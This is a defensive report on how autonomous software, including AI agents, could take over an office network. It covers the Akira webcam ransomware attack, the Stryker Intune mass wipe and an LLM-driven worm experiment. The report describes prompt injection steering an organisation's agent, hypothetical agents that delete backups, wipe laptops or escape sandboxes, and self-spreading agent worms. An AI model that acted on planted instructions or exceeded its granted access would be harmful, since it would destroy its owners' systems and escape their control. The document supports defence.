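# Loss of control over networked workplace devices: how autonomous software could take over an organisation's systems, and what defends against it

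## Workplace networks, connected devices and the meaning of loss of control

A modern office network connects laptops and phones to servers, printers, cameras, door locks and internet services. Organisations are now adding AI agents to it. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) connected to tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. It uses these tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. With enough access, an agent that can operate other software can also operate the network. Autonomous software, whether an attacker's or the organisation's own, could therefore take control of the network from its owner. Self-spreading malware came close to doing this in 2016 and 2017, before capable agents existed, and those outbreaks are the baseline for judging what agents change.

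### The parts of an office network

In a firm of about two hundred people, most of the machines that staff notice are endpoints, which are the computers and phones that people use and the firm manages. Servers, in a back room or a rented data centre, hold shared files and run business programs. Cloud accounts let staff reach their email, documents and customer records from anywhere with an internet connection. Connected devices are office equipment on the network other than ordinary computers. The UK government's *Cyber security in enterprise connected devices* includes printers, cameras, video-conferencing systems, building entry systems and room-booking systems in this group, and heating controllers also belong in it.

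A small IT department cannot look after all this one machine at a time, so it uses a device-management console, a central service from which administrators configure, update, lock or erase the firm's devices. Access to nearly everything depends on credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a system. When a system receives a valid credential, it grants the access attached to it, and it usually cannot detect whether the owner, a thief or a program presented it.

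| Part of the network | What it can usually reach | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Its user's files, email and cloud accounts; often other endpoints nearby | The user, at the power button; administrators, remotely |
| Server | Many endpoints and other servers, sometimes the backups | Administrators or the hosting company |
| Connected device | Whatever shares its part of the network; often its maker's online service | Anyone who can pull the plug, if someone notices a problem |
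| Cloud account | Its holder's mail, documents and shared folders, from anywhere | An administrator who suspends the account; the cloud provider |
| Device-management console | Every device enrolled in it, in every office | A handful of senior administrators; the vendor |
| AI agent | Everything that its tools and credentials open | The person who started it; an administrator who cancels its credentials; the model's host, if there is one |

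The console can control the most devices, and they are designed to accept its commands as legitimate. A laptop carries out an erase command whether it came from an administrator or from someone using that administrator's stolen credential.

An agent can affect only the systems it has access to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish an agent's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has to act on the world, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. An agent that arranges meetings needs a calendar, but if it signs in with an employee's full account, it also gets that employee's mailbox and shared folders. Stopping an agent is harder than closing a program, because the messages it has sent, the accounts it has created and the jobs it has scheduled on other machines remain. A company that hosts the underlying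 model can cut off the service, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

Connected devices get less attention than either, and the little testing that governments have published suggests that they need more. NCC Group's *Enterprise Connected Device Vulnerability Assessment* (2024), funded by the British government, reports tests done in early 2023 on eight products: a cheaper and a more expensive model each of camera, internet phone, meeting-room panel and network storage unit. The testers found 50 security problems and rated one critical and nine high. Seven of the nine were in the phones, and the more expensive phone did slightly worse than the cheaper one. It also stored credentials for other services in readable form, so an intruder who took over the phone could have used them on those services. Outdated software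 was common, and one device started up with code more than 15 years old.

Eight products from 2023 cannot represent the whole market, and some of the attacks required physical access to the device. The risk also depends on which network an office connects such equipment to. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views on enterprise connected device security*, updated in April 2026, notes that businesses quite commonly keep it on the same network as critical systems and sensitive data. A vulnerable phone poses a much greater risk there than it would on an isolated network.

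### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, and each stage has its own defences. The names and number of stages vary by scheme, but most include entry, gaining higher privileges, lateral movement, persistence and damage.

At the entry stage, an intruder gains the use of one machine or account. The intruder can do this with a stolen or guessed credential, or with an exploit, which is a working method of using a vulnerability (a flaw in a system). Organisations defend against entry by installing patches (the makers' corrections for known flaws), asking for a second proof of identity at login, and setting firewalls to block unneeded traffic.

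An ordinary account seldom lets an intruder disable security software or read everyone's files, so the intruder next seeks an administrator's rights. The defence is least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs. CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, advises that even people who need administrator accounts should use them only when necessary. On most of the devices that NCC Group tested, an intruder would barely have needed this step. Every process already ran with full rights, so a flaw in any one of them could give an intruder control of the whole device.

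Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The main obstacle to it is segmentation, which divides a network so that machines in one part cannot freely reach those in another. A camera needs a connection to the recorder that stores its footage, but not to the payroll server. CISA also recommends blocking direct traffic between workstations, which rarely need to exchange data. On computers, administrators can add endpoint detection software, which detects and blocks malicious activity on the machine where it runs. Most cameras and door locks cannot run this software, so their owners have to rely on protections in the surrounding network.

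Persistence is anything that lets an intruder keep access after a restart or a password change, such as a hidden account or a program that runs at startup. Administrators counter it by reinstalling machines from clean copies, cancelling credentials and looking for accounts that nobody can explain.

An intruder may steal data, encrypt it for ransom or erase it. How long the damage lasts depends largely on whether the organisation has backups that it has tested and that the intruder cannot reach. Rehearsing the response matters too. England's Department of Health had a plan for a cyber attack but had not tested it locally. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that when the attack came, it was unclear at first who should lead, many local bodies had no working email, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

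### Three outbreaks before AI agents

WannaCry, the software that attacked the health service, was a worm, meaning that it could copy itself from machine to machine without human help. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking machines and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office found that it infected 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. The worm also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, or 1 per cent of the stock. These figures exclude equipment that staff disconnected to protect it.

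Nearly all of this was avoidable. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent trusts two alerts asking them to install it. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that the patch covered. Some scanners had the much older Windows XP built in, which Microsoft no longer patched, and the hospitals could not update such equipment themselves. They could have protected it by isolating it from the rest of the network, though this would have required some manual work. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry that evening by activating a kill switch, a mechanism inside the program that shut down its locking function.

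NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017 and could spread even to computers that had been patched. The attackers had entered the systems of a Ukrainian tax accounting software developer by mid-April, and they used its program to deliver the malware. Once inside a network, NotPetya could use the same exploit as WannaCry and one other, but Microsoft's March patch blocked both. CISA found that another method was more effective in most cases. NotPetya stole credentials from the infected computer and used them to log in to the next one with Windows' own administration tools, and a fully patched machine could accept such a login as genuine. According to Microsoft (2017), a single infected machine was enough to affect a network.

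Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that patching a finite set of flaws has been enough to interrupt the spread of earlier worms. That is fair for WannaCry, but to defend against NotPetya an organisation also needed least privilege, barriers between workstations and backups it could restore.

The shipping company Maersk had to restore almost all of its systems. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes its chairman as saying that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Fortune (2018) put the cost at up to $300 million. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers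 Charged*. The indictment puts the combined losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites much rougher estimates of as much as $10 billion in losses worldwide.

A year earlier, Mirai had spread through connected devices instead of office computers. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues traced it to cameras, video recorders, routers and printers. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000, and peaked at about 600,000. It got into devices by trying a fixed list of 62 usernames and passwords, many of them set by manufacturers. Mirai spread by itself, but its human operators ordered the infected devices to flood chosen websites and services with traffic. The researchers counted more than 15,000 such attacks.

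Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again if its password stayed the same, so the lasting remedy was to change the password. Britain has since banned universal default passwords on consumer products, under rules that took effect in April 2024. The UK government acknowledges that those rules do not cover equipment that only businesses can buy.

All three programs carried a fixed set of methods, which defenders could list and block one by one. A person had to write any new method, and rival operators did so after Mirai's source code became public on 30 September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues recovered 48 different password lists from the variants, containing 371 distinct passwords in total. One variant added an exploit for home routers that caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in late November, about two months after the code's release. Guan and colleagues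 have since tested a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out its methods separately for each machine it encounters. Blocking a list of known methods protects much less against such a program.

### How an agent comes to act against the network

The older worms all came from outside the network, but an agent may already be inside, with a login that the organisation gave it, and this changes which defences matter. An organisation can lose control of its office network in three ways.

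An outside agent can break in. It then has to get through the same stages as a human intruder or a worm, and every defence described above applies to it. It may differ from them in its pace and its ability to try something else when one method fails.

An organisation's own agent can also exceed its task. Suppose an employee asks an agent to free space on a server and it deletes the backups. Firewalls, login checks and patches would not prevent this, because no one broke in, the credential was valid and there was no flaw to fix. The remaining defences are least privilege, human approval for irreversible steps, and monitoring of what the agent does. Developers who test agents also use a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the program away from other systems.

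In the remaining route, outside text steers the organisation's own agent. Prompt injection is text planted in a message, page or file that an agent treats as an instruction. The person who planted it needs no password and may never connect to the network, because the agent already has access. Guan and colleagues mention earlier research in which such text, aimed at AI email assistants, also spread copies of itself. Filtering can remove some planted instructions, but the damage a missed one can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do after reading it.

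Some real incidents fit more than one of these categories. If a test agent escapes its sandbox and enters another company's servers, its developer would see an agent that exceeded its task, while the other company would see a break-in by an outside agent.

### Ordinary compromise and loss of control

When a criminal group takes over an office network, the organisation loses control of its machines to people who can call off the attack, hand over a decryption key or surrender to the police. This is ordinary compromise, even if the group uses an AI agent that follows its instructions.

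Loss of control over an AI system means that the people responsible for it cannot direct, limit or stop it. This definition follows the common ground that Stix and colleagues found in the literature, although definitions differ, mainly on whether people can later regain control. Some are much broader, such as the one in a bill before the US Senate, quoted by the same researchers, which would include any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, that includes an agent that tidies a folder nobody asked it to touch. In cybersecurity, the phrase can also refer to unauthorised access to personal data, with no AI involved.

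Under the working definition, loss of control depends on whether the people responsible for the software can still stop it, not on the scale of the harm. An attacker who erases every laptop in a company through its management console has compromised the company, but this is not loss of control if the attacker could have chosen not to do it. An office agent that keeps changing door permissions while administrators try and fail to shut it out is out of control, even if the inconvenience is slight. When attackers run an agent from outside the organisation, they are the people responsible, so the test is whether they could still call it back. Planted text is harder to classify because its author chose the instruction but may be unable to withdraw it once an agent has begun to act.

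NotPetya was not an AI system, so it falls outside the definition, but it shows how a deliberate attack can leave nobody able to undo the damage. CISA found no evidence of a link between each machine's encryption key and the identifier that the victim was supposed to send with the ransom, so the attackers may have been unable to decrypt the files even for victims who paid. The email provider had also closed the address that victims were supposed to write to.

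## Ransomware launched from an office webcam, 2025

In March 2025 the cybersecurity consultancy S-RM described an attack in which criminals encrypted a company's files from one of its own webcams. The company's endpoint detection software caught the ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment, when the attackers first tried to run it on a server. They then moved to the webcam, which the software did not cover. People ran this attack and could have called it off, so it was an ordinary compromise rather than a loss of control, but an AI agent could use the same route if it found it.

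### From a blocked server to an unmonitored camera

S-RM attributed the attack to Akira, a criminal group that offers its ransomware as a service. Akira accounted for 15 per cent of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024. IT Brew, citing CISA, reports that by January 2024 the group had hit more than 250 organisations and taken about $42 million in ransoms.

The attackers got in through a remote-access service that the company had exposed to the internet, according to S-RM's *Camera off* (2025). They installed a legitimate remote-management program to keep their access, and they copied data out of the network. Then they moved to a server through the remote-desktop function that administrators use, which made their activity harder to distinguish from normal work. They placed the ransomware on a Windows server in a compressed file, but the endpoint detection software quarantined the file before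 they could unpack it.

The attackers scanned the internal network and found other devices they could reach, including webcams and a fingerprint scanner. S-RM's detailed account puts this scan before the blocked attempt, but its summary puts it afterwards, as does *Akira ransomware group bypasses EDR via a webcam*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. If the scan came first, a company watching for scans would have had a chance to respond before any ransomware arrived.

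S-RM thinks the attackers probably chose one webcam for three reasons. It had critical vulnerabilities, including one that allowed remote commands. It ran a small version of the Linux operating system, for which Akira already had ransomware. It also had no endpoint detection software, and S-RM doubts that any would have fitted in its limited storage.

The attackers used the camera to open shared folders on the network and encrypt the files in them. The ransomware ran on the camera, where the endpoint detection software on the server could not observe it. The server received only requests to read and rewrite files, which are routine for a file server. S-RM believes the unusual volume of these requests from a camera might have alerted the security team, but nobody was monitoring the camera.

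A patch for the camera existed, but the attackers were already inside the network and had stolen data before they turned to the camera, and they had found other devices that they might have tried next. TechRadar's *Hackers spotted using unsecured webcam to launch cyberattack* therefore goes too far in concluding that timely patching could have prevented the entire attack. Segmenting the network would have helped more, because a camera with no path to the file servers cannot encrypt what is on them, whatever flaws it has. S-RM recommends segmentation, and also advises companies to monitor the traffic from such devices, replace default passwords and switch devices off when not in use. The public accounts do not include the victim's name or whether it paid.

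People made the important decisions in this attack. They saw that the server was closed to them, matched a device on the network to ransomware they already had, and changed their plan. Mirai, with its fixed list of passwords, could not have worked out that a camera could be a route to a company's files. The Akira case is therefore evidence that such a route exists, but not that software would find it unaided. Experiments such as Guan and colleagues' test of a worm can address that question. S-RM notes that the attackers began soon after picking the camera, so the step may have taken them little effort.

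### Why connected devices are weak points

Other attackers had used connected devices to break into corporate networks years before Akira launched ransomware from a webcam. In April 2019 Microsoft's researchers discovered that a state-backed group, which the company calls Strontium, had been breaking into an internet phone, an office printer and a video decoder at several customers' sites. Two of the devices still had the manufacturer's password and the third lacked its latest security update, according to Microsoft's *Corporate IoT* (2019). The group used the devices to enter corporate networks, listen to local traffic and search for accounts with higher privileges. It also left a small program on each device to keep its access. Microsoft caught the intrusions early, so it could not establish what the group was after.

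None of this required an unknown flaw or a new technique. The weaknesses were ordinary ones, and they persist for practical reasons.

Many of these devices have too little capacity to run security software, so administrators have to judge their behaviour by their network traffic. Microsoft gives the example of a printer that starts browsing the company's document store, which should prompt someone to investigate.

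Patching is also slow. Forescout's *The Riskiest Connected Devices in 2026* (2026), which draws on data from millions of devices, finds that equipment with specialised operating systems rarely applies patches automatically. It is also difficult to know which version each device runs. Internet phones and printers are among the devices that most often run outdated software. An office may also keep using a door reader or camera long after its maker has stopped issuing updates. S-RM points out that companies tend to patch their most business-critical systems first. This is sensible when time is limited, but it means that cameras are among the last devices patched, even when they can reach a critical system.

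Default passwords remain common, and Forescout found them on many printers. But a better password does not always help. Tech Monitor reported that some of the flaws NCC Group found when it tested office devices could let an attacker take full control of a device over the network without logging in.

It is also often unclear who is responsible for maintaining the equipment. A facilities manager may order door readers and a contractor may fit them, while the IT department runs the network they join. Each can reasonably assume that another handles the updates. Forescout describes a similar problem with time clocks and badge readers, which outside installers set up and security teams then overlook, even though time clocks often connect to payroll systems. In 2019 Microsoft wrote that in most cases a customer's IT operations centre did not know such devices were on its network. Several of Microsoft's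 recommendations are therefore administrative, including approving and listing every device, and writing security duties and audits into contracts with any company that manages the equipment.

About 58 per cent of British businesses require no security or procurement checks when they buy connected devices, according to the UK government's *Call for views on the cyber security of enterprise connected devices* (2025). However, ISMS.online's *The government is consulting on an enterprise IoT security law* traces this figure to 2021 data.

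### How many devices, and how exposed

The largest recent counts come from companies that sell protection for these devices and so gain when customers worry about them. Davila and Zou (2025), in *2025 Report Exposes Widespread Device Security Risks*, analysed more than 27 million devices on the networks of 1,803 customers of their employer, the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found 32.5 per cent of the devices were outside the IT department's control. This group includes smart televisions and thermostats, but also phones and laptops employees bring from home. According to the company's podcast episode *Don't Leave Them to Their Own Devices*, more than 21 per cent of connected devices had known vulnerabilities.

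Davila and Zou put the average network at about 35,000 devices of 80 types. Dividing 27 million devices among 1,803 customers gives only about 15,000 each, and they do not explain the difference. A network of either size would belong to a large organisation, and an office of two hundred people would have far fewer devices.

Their finding on segmentation is the most relevant to the Akira case. They rated 77.74 per cent of networks as poorly segmented, meaning that neither ordinary computers nor connected devices made up more than 55 per cent of the machines on a given part of the network. This measure is rough, because a part with 60 per cent laptops and 40 per cent cameras would pass even if every camera could reach every laptop. A more evenly mixed part would fail even if its administrators had blocked traffic between the machines. Still, the result suggests that most of these customers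 had not put their cameras and printers on a separate network.

In the same data, nearly 39 per cent of the computers and servers in the companies' own directories also had no active endpoint detection software, so an attacker blocked on one server might have found another without it. Similarly, only 40 per cent of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024 involved a victim that had installed such software to any extent.

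Forescout, which sells device monitoring, scores the risk of each type of device from 1 to 10. The score combines the device's flaws, its exposure to the internet and the harm a takeover could do, so a high rank does not mean that attackers use the device often. In Forescout's data from the first week of February 2026, internet phones scored highest among everyday connected devices, followed by printers, time clocks, video recorders and badge readers. Door-control systems, which could be tampered with to change who can enter, came second in a separate group of industrial and building equipment.

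Telnet, an old method of managing devices remotely, sends everything, including passwords, without encryption. Forescout found that the share of devices with Telnet open had risen since the previous year's report, from 3 to 12 per cent in financial services and from 5 to 12 per cent in manufacturing. Forescout cautions that the two reports cover different periods, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

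### What the law requires of manufacturers

Britain's ban on universal default passwords is one of three requirements for products that consumers can buy. The UK government's *Regulations*, a guidance page for manufacturers and sellers, sets out the other two. Manufacturers must publish a way to report security problems and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. Disclosing this period does not by itself lengthen it.

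A webcam on sale to the public therefore has to meet these requirements even if it is used in a meeting room. Laptops, desktop computers and tablets are generally exempt unless they can connect to a mobile phone network.

The UK government has tried to fill the gap for business equipment with voluntary measures. It published 11 design principles in 2022, but few manufacturers adopted them. In 2025 it consulted on stronger measures. Of the 98 people and organisations that answered a question about new legal duties for manufacturers, 78 per cent supported them. Respondents chose to take part, and a quarter of the organisations among them were cyber security providers, so this figure does not measure opinion across business. In its April 2026 response, the government committed only to assessing options for regulation, and warned that new primary legislation can take several years.

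The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it applies to hardware and software that connects directly or indirectly to another device or a network, a description that fits business printers and door-entry systems as well as consumer webcams. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents affecting their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Most of the other duties, which concern how manufacturers design, develop and maintain their products, apply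 from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

| Office equipment | UK rules, since April 2024 | EU reporting duty, since September 2026 | Most other EU duties, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam that consumers can also buy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Printer or door-entry system that only businesses can buy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laptop | Only if it can connect to a mobile network | Yes | Yes |
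| Product already on the market before 11 December 2027 | Depends on the type of product | Yes | Only if someone substantially modifies it after that date |

The exception for older products will affect offices for years, because they keep this equipment so long. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the reporting duty applies whatever a product's age and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting it. The duty to deal with vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. If attackers exploit a flaw in a camera that an office installed in 2025, the manufacturer must report the exploitation once it becomes aware of it, but the Act generally does not require the manufacturer to supply a fix.

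Both laws impose duties on the companies that make and sell the equipment. Neither requires an office to install available patches or to keep its cameras on a separate network from its file servers. A patch was already available for the webcam that Akira used.

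## The mass wiping of Stryker's devices, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased tens of thousands of computers and phones used by staff at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment with about 56,000 employees. They used the company's own device-management console, which could already erase every enrolled device, whereas the criminals in the Akira case had needed a device that the security software did not cover.

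### Three hours on 11 March

The console was Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that administrators open in a web browser. In a letter to customers five days later, Stryker (2026) confirmed that an intruder had used Intune to carry out the wipe, which left laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. The company did not explain in the letter how the intruder got in.

The most detailed account of the wiping, relayed in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026), comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. In this account, the attackers took over an administrator's account and created a new Global Administrator account, which carries the highest level of access to an organisation's Microsoft cloud services. They erased devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, which was 1 to 4 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters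 in Michigan. Analysts cited in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) said the attackers obtained an administrator's access, probably by stealing a credential or raising an account's privileges, and then used a standard function of Intune without breaching Intune itself.

Stryker at first said it had found no malware, and many reports repeated this. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) revised the statement on 23 March, after investigators found a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, and the attackers did not need malware to erase the devices, but endpoint detection software may have had a chance to find the file before the wipe began.

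The wipe also reached employees' own phones. Krebs on Security (2026) cites an Irish newspaper's interview with an unnamed employee, who said that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost its contents. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* includes similar, unconfirmed posts from people who said they worked for Stryker. One of them, who reported being in Australia, said they had lost all the personal data on their enrolled devices and could no longer log in to many accounts because they had relied on a phone for login codes.

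A group called Handala claimed responsibility and called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. Palo Alto Networks links the group to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. On the day of the attack, Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) noted that neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian group's involvement, and Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* (2026) still records no confirmation from the company. Whoever the attackers were, they could have chosen not to send the wipe command, so this was an ordinary compromise.

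### Conflicting counts of the erased devices

Public figures for the number of devices wiped range from "thousands", according to McCann and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), to more than 200,000. Seven weeks after the attack, Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, mentioned 40,000 wiped laptops and an unspecified number of phones (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

| Count | What it covers | Who gave it |
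|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 | Servers, mobile devices and other systems | The attackers, in a statement reported by Krebs on Security |
| Nearly 80,000 | Devices erased in three hours | BleepingComputer's unnamed source, relayed by Paganini |
| 40,000 | Laptops only | Stryker's chief executive, on the earnings call |
| "Thousands" | Devices enrolled in Intune | McCann; Alston & Bird |

The two middle figures are compatible if phones and other machines made up the remaining 40,000 or so. The attackers' figure is the least credible. It would mean more than three devices for every employee, and Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate. In the same statement, the group claimed to have shut Stryker offices in 79 countries, but the company's website listed staff in 61.

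The group also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but McCann reports that Stryker's investigators found no indication of this. Current and former employees nevertheless sued the company. In June, Stryker asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had accessed their personal information (Dorsey, 2026, *Stryker Says Data Breach Suit Built On Speculation*).

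### Three weeks without production

Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland on the first day, and staff there used WhatsApp to find out when they could return. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals had to place orders by hand through sales representatives, and shipping delays forced some to reschedule operations that needed patient-specific implants. Lobo told investors that the company could not make products for almost three weeks. Its factories were fully operational again in the week of 1 April.

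Stryker's medical products kept working. The company said that its connected hospital beds and defibrillators operated independently of its network, and that several of its hospital communication services ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Because of this segmentation, control of the office computers gave the attackers no route to bedside equipment. Lobo said that some hospitals still kept Stryker's representatives out for a time as a precaution, and that the company lost some urgent cases as a result.

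Stryker has not put a total cost on the attack. It said in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator the same day, that it had not yet determined the impact. In its results for January to March, Stryker (2026) reported sales of $6.0 billion, up 2.6 per cent on the year before. According to MedTech Dive, sales had grown by at least 10 per cent in every quarter of 2025, and one bank's analyst calculated that organic sales, which exclude acquisitions and currency movements, fell about $317 million short of analysts' forecasts. That figure measures only the shortfall against forecasts and excludes the cost of repairs.

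Adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5 per cent, but Stryker attributed part of the fall to tariffs and interest payments. Much of the missing revenue was probably delayed rather than lost. The company kept its sales forecast for the year, and Quartr's *Stryker (SYK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts organic growth in the next quarter at 9 per cent.

### Why the devices carried out the command

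Companies sometimes need to wipe a device remotely, such as a laptop left on a train. To make this possible, they enrol each device in the management service beforehand, which sets the device to accept the service's commands. When an administrator requests a wipe, the service checks that the account has permission and sends the command to the device. The device checks that the command came from the service. Neither check would show that a credential was stolen, or that the company had no reason to erase 80,000 devices in one night.

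A console is therefore a single point of failure, a part whose failure affects everything that depends on it. Alston & Bird point out that an intruder who takes over a console can affect thousands of devices at once through the organisation's own trusted equipment.

Defences that matter in other intrusions do little at this stage. Endpoint detection software blocked Akira's ransomware by detecting a malicious file, but a wipe is a legitimate operating system function. Segmentation can keep one laptop from reaching another, but every laptop needs a connection to the console. Patching Intune would not have helped, because the attackers did not need a flaw in it.

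The wipe also left little time to respond, because it erased 80,000 devices in three hours, or more than seven every second. Krebs on Security found Reddit users who said they worked for Stryker and that the company had told them to uninstall Intune urgently. A phone removed from Intune no longer takes commands from it, so this could have saved any phones the wipe had not yet reached. The company had also lost many of the laptops and phones that staff would normally have used to organise the repair.

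### What a second administrator's approval can stop

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged American organisations to tighten the settings of their device-management systems. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert, which makes three main recommendations, each protecting against a different failure.

One defence is least privilege for administrators. Intune lets a company limit both the actions an administrator may take and the devices they apply to. A support worker in Cork might be able to reset laptops in Cork but not in Michigan, and anyone who stole that worker's credential would have the same limits. These limits do not help if the thief obtains a Global Administrator account, as the attackers reportedly did at Stryker. CISA therefore also points to tools that grant high privileges only for the time an administrator needs them, so that a stolen account has fewer powers for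 most of the day.

CISA also calls for sign-in that resists phishing, which is tricking people into giving away their credentials, often on a fake login page. A physical security key, for example, works only with the genuine site, so the victim has no code to hand over. Requiring one would stop an attacker who had only a stolen password, but not a dishonest administrator or an intruder who already controlled a computer on which an administrator had signed in. The public accounts do not establish how the attackers got in, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether this measure would have kept them out.

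The most important recommendation for an attack like this one is to require approval by a second administrator. Under Microsoft's Multi Admin Approval setting, a request to wipe a device waits until another administrator's account approves it, so one stolen account is not enough. The approver also sees the request before any device is wiped, whereas an alarm might sound only after the first thousand had been wiped.

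The protection depends on who can appoint administrators. An intruder who can use one account to create another can make a request from the first and approve it from the second. This is a practical concern because a new Global Administrator account was reportedly created at Stryker. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* quotes Microsoft's advice to require approval for wipes, for changes to administrators' roles and for sending scripts to devices. A script is a short program, and one sent to every computer can do as much damage as a wipe command. The organisation also has to protect the list of approvers, because an intruder who can edit it can bypass the approval rule.

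Even a well-protected approval rule has limits. A busy administrator may approve a request without reading it. A firm of two hundred people may have only one administrator on duty, so it needs an emergency procedure that does not become a way round the rule. Attackers may also go through the console's software instead of an administrator's account. In April 2026, attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in a device-management product from the security company Fortinet, according to Business Standard. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned that the flaw could let an attacker run commands on the management server without logging in. Patching and limiting access to the server protect against such an attack, which may never trigger the approval rule.

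None of these measures restores an erased device, so the organisation still needs backups that the console cannot reach. For personal phones, a simpler precaution is to use the forms of enrolment, offered by both Apple and Google, that let an employer remove work data but not erase the whole phone.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Even without an attacker, a trusted channel can disable computers on a much larger scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its endpoint detection software, and Windows computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was out of proportion to that share.

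CrowdStrike's own review found that the update relied on 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's checks had failed to catch the error, and the company had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each of these in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, and a computer with an encrypted disk also needed its recovery key. For an organisation with thousands of machines in many offices, this took days of manual work. The files on the disks were usually intact, whereas the Stryker wipe erased the files on the laptops it hit.

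An approval rule like the one CISA recommends would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because their administrators did not approve updates of this kind individually. Even customers who had chosen to delay new versions received this update. CrowdStrike had to provide the remedy itself, and it later committed to releasing such updates in stages, so that an error would show up on a few machines first. Staging could also limit a mass wipe. If a console paused after erasing fifty devices, staff would have time to notice before it continued.

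Neither event involved an AI agent. People sent the commands at Stryker, and an ordinary programming error caused the CrowdStrike outage.

### AI agents in the device-management console

Suppliers have begun to add AI agents to these consoles. In March 2025 Microsoft announced one for Intune that ranks the vulnerabilities on a company's devices and, with an administrator's approval, speeds up the installation of Windows patches. In November 2025 it presented several more, including one that looks for disused devices a company could remove from its records and another that recommends whether to approve requests waiting for a second administrator. As Microsoft described these agents, a person still made the final decision.

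An agent that can erase devices without this step could accidentally cause losses like Stryker's. Suppose an administrator asks it to wipe laptops that nobody has used for ninety days, and a fault in the records makes half the company's laptops look idle. The commands would be valid, so the laptops would carry them out, as Stryker's devices did.

Least privilege would help, because an agent that lists idle laptops needs permission to read the records but not to erase anything. If the agent did have permission to erase devices, a limit on the number per request would contain the error. A second approval would also help if the approver checked the list against something other than the agent's summary. If the approver relied on another agent that read the same faulty records, the second approval would add very little.

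Administrators who noticed the mistake could stop the agent from sending new commands by cancelling its credential. They would not have lost control of the agent under the working definition, but they would still have to rebuild every laptop it had already erased.

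## Two test networks: a language-model worm and a 32-step attack

People chose the route in both the Akira attack and the wiping at Stryker. To find out whether software could choose one by itself, researchers have released AI agents into simulated company networks. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm around a small open-weight model and let it spread for a week at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had some of the most capable commercial models try to take over whole networks. The worm experiment helps show whether an attack could continue with nobody directing it, while AISI's tests help show how strong a network has to be to withstand the best current models.

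### A worm that works out its own methods

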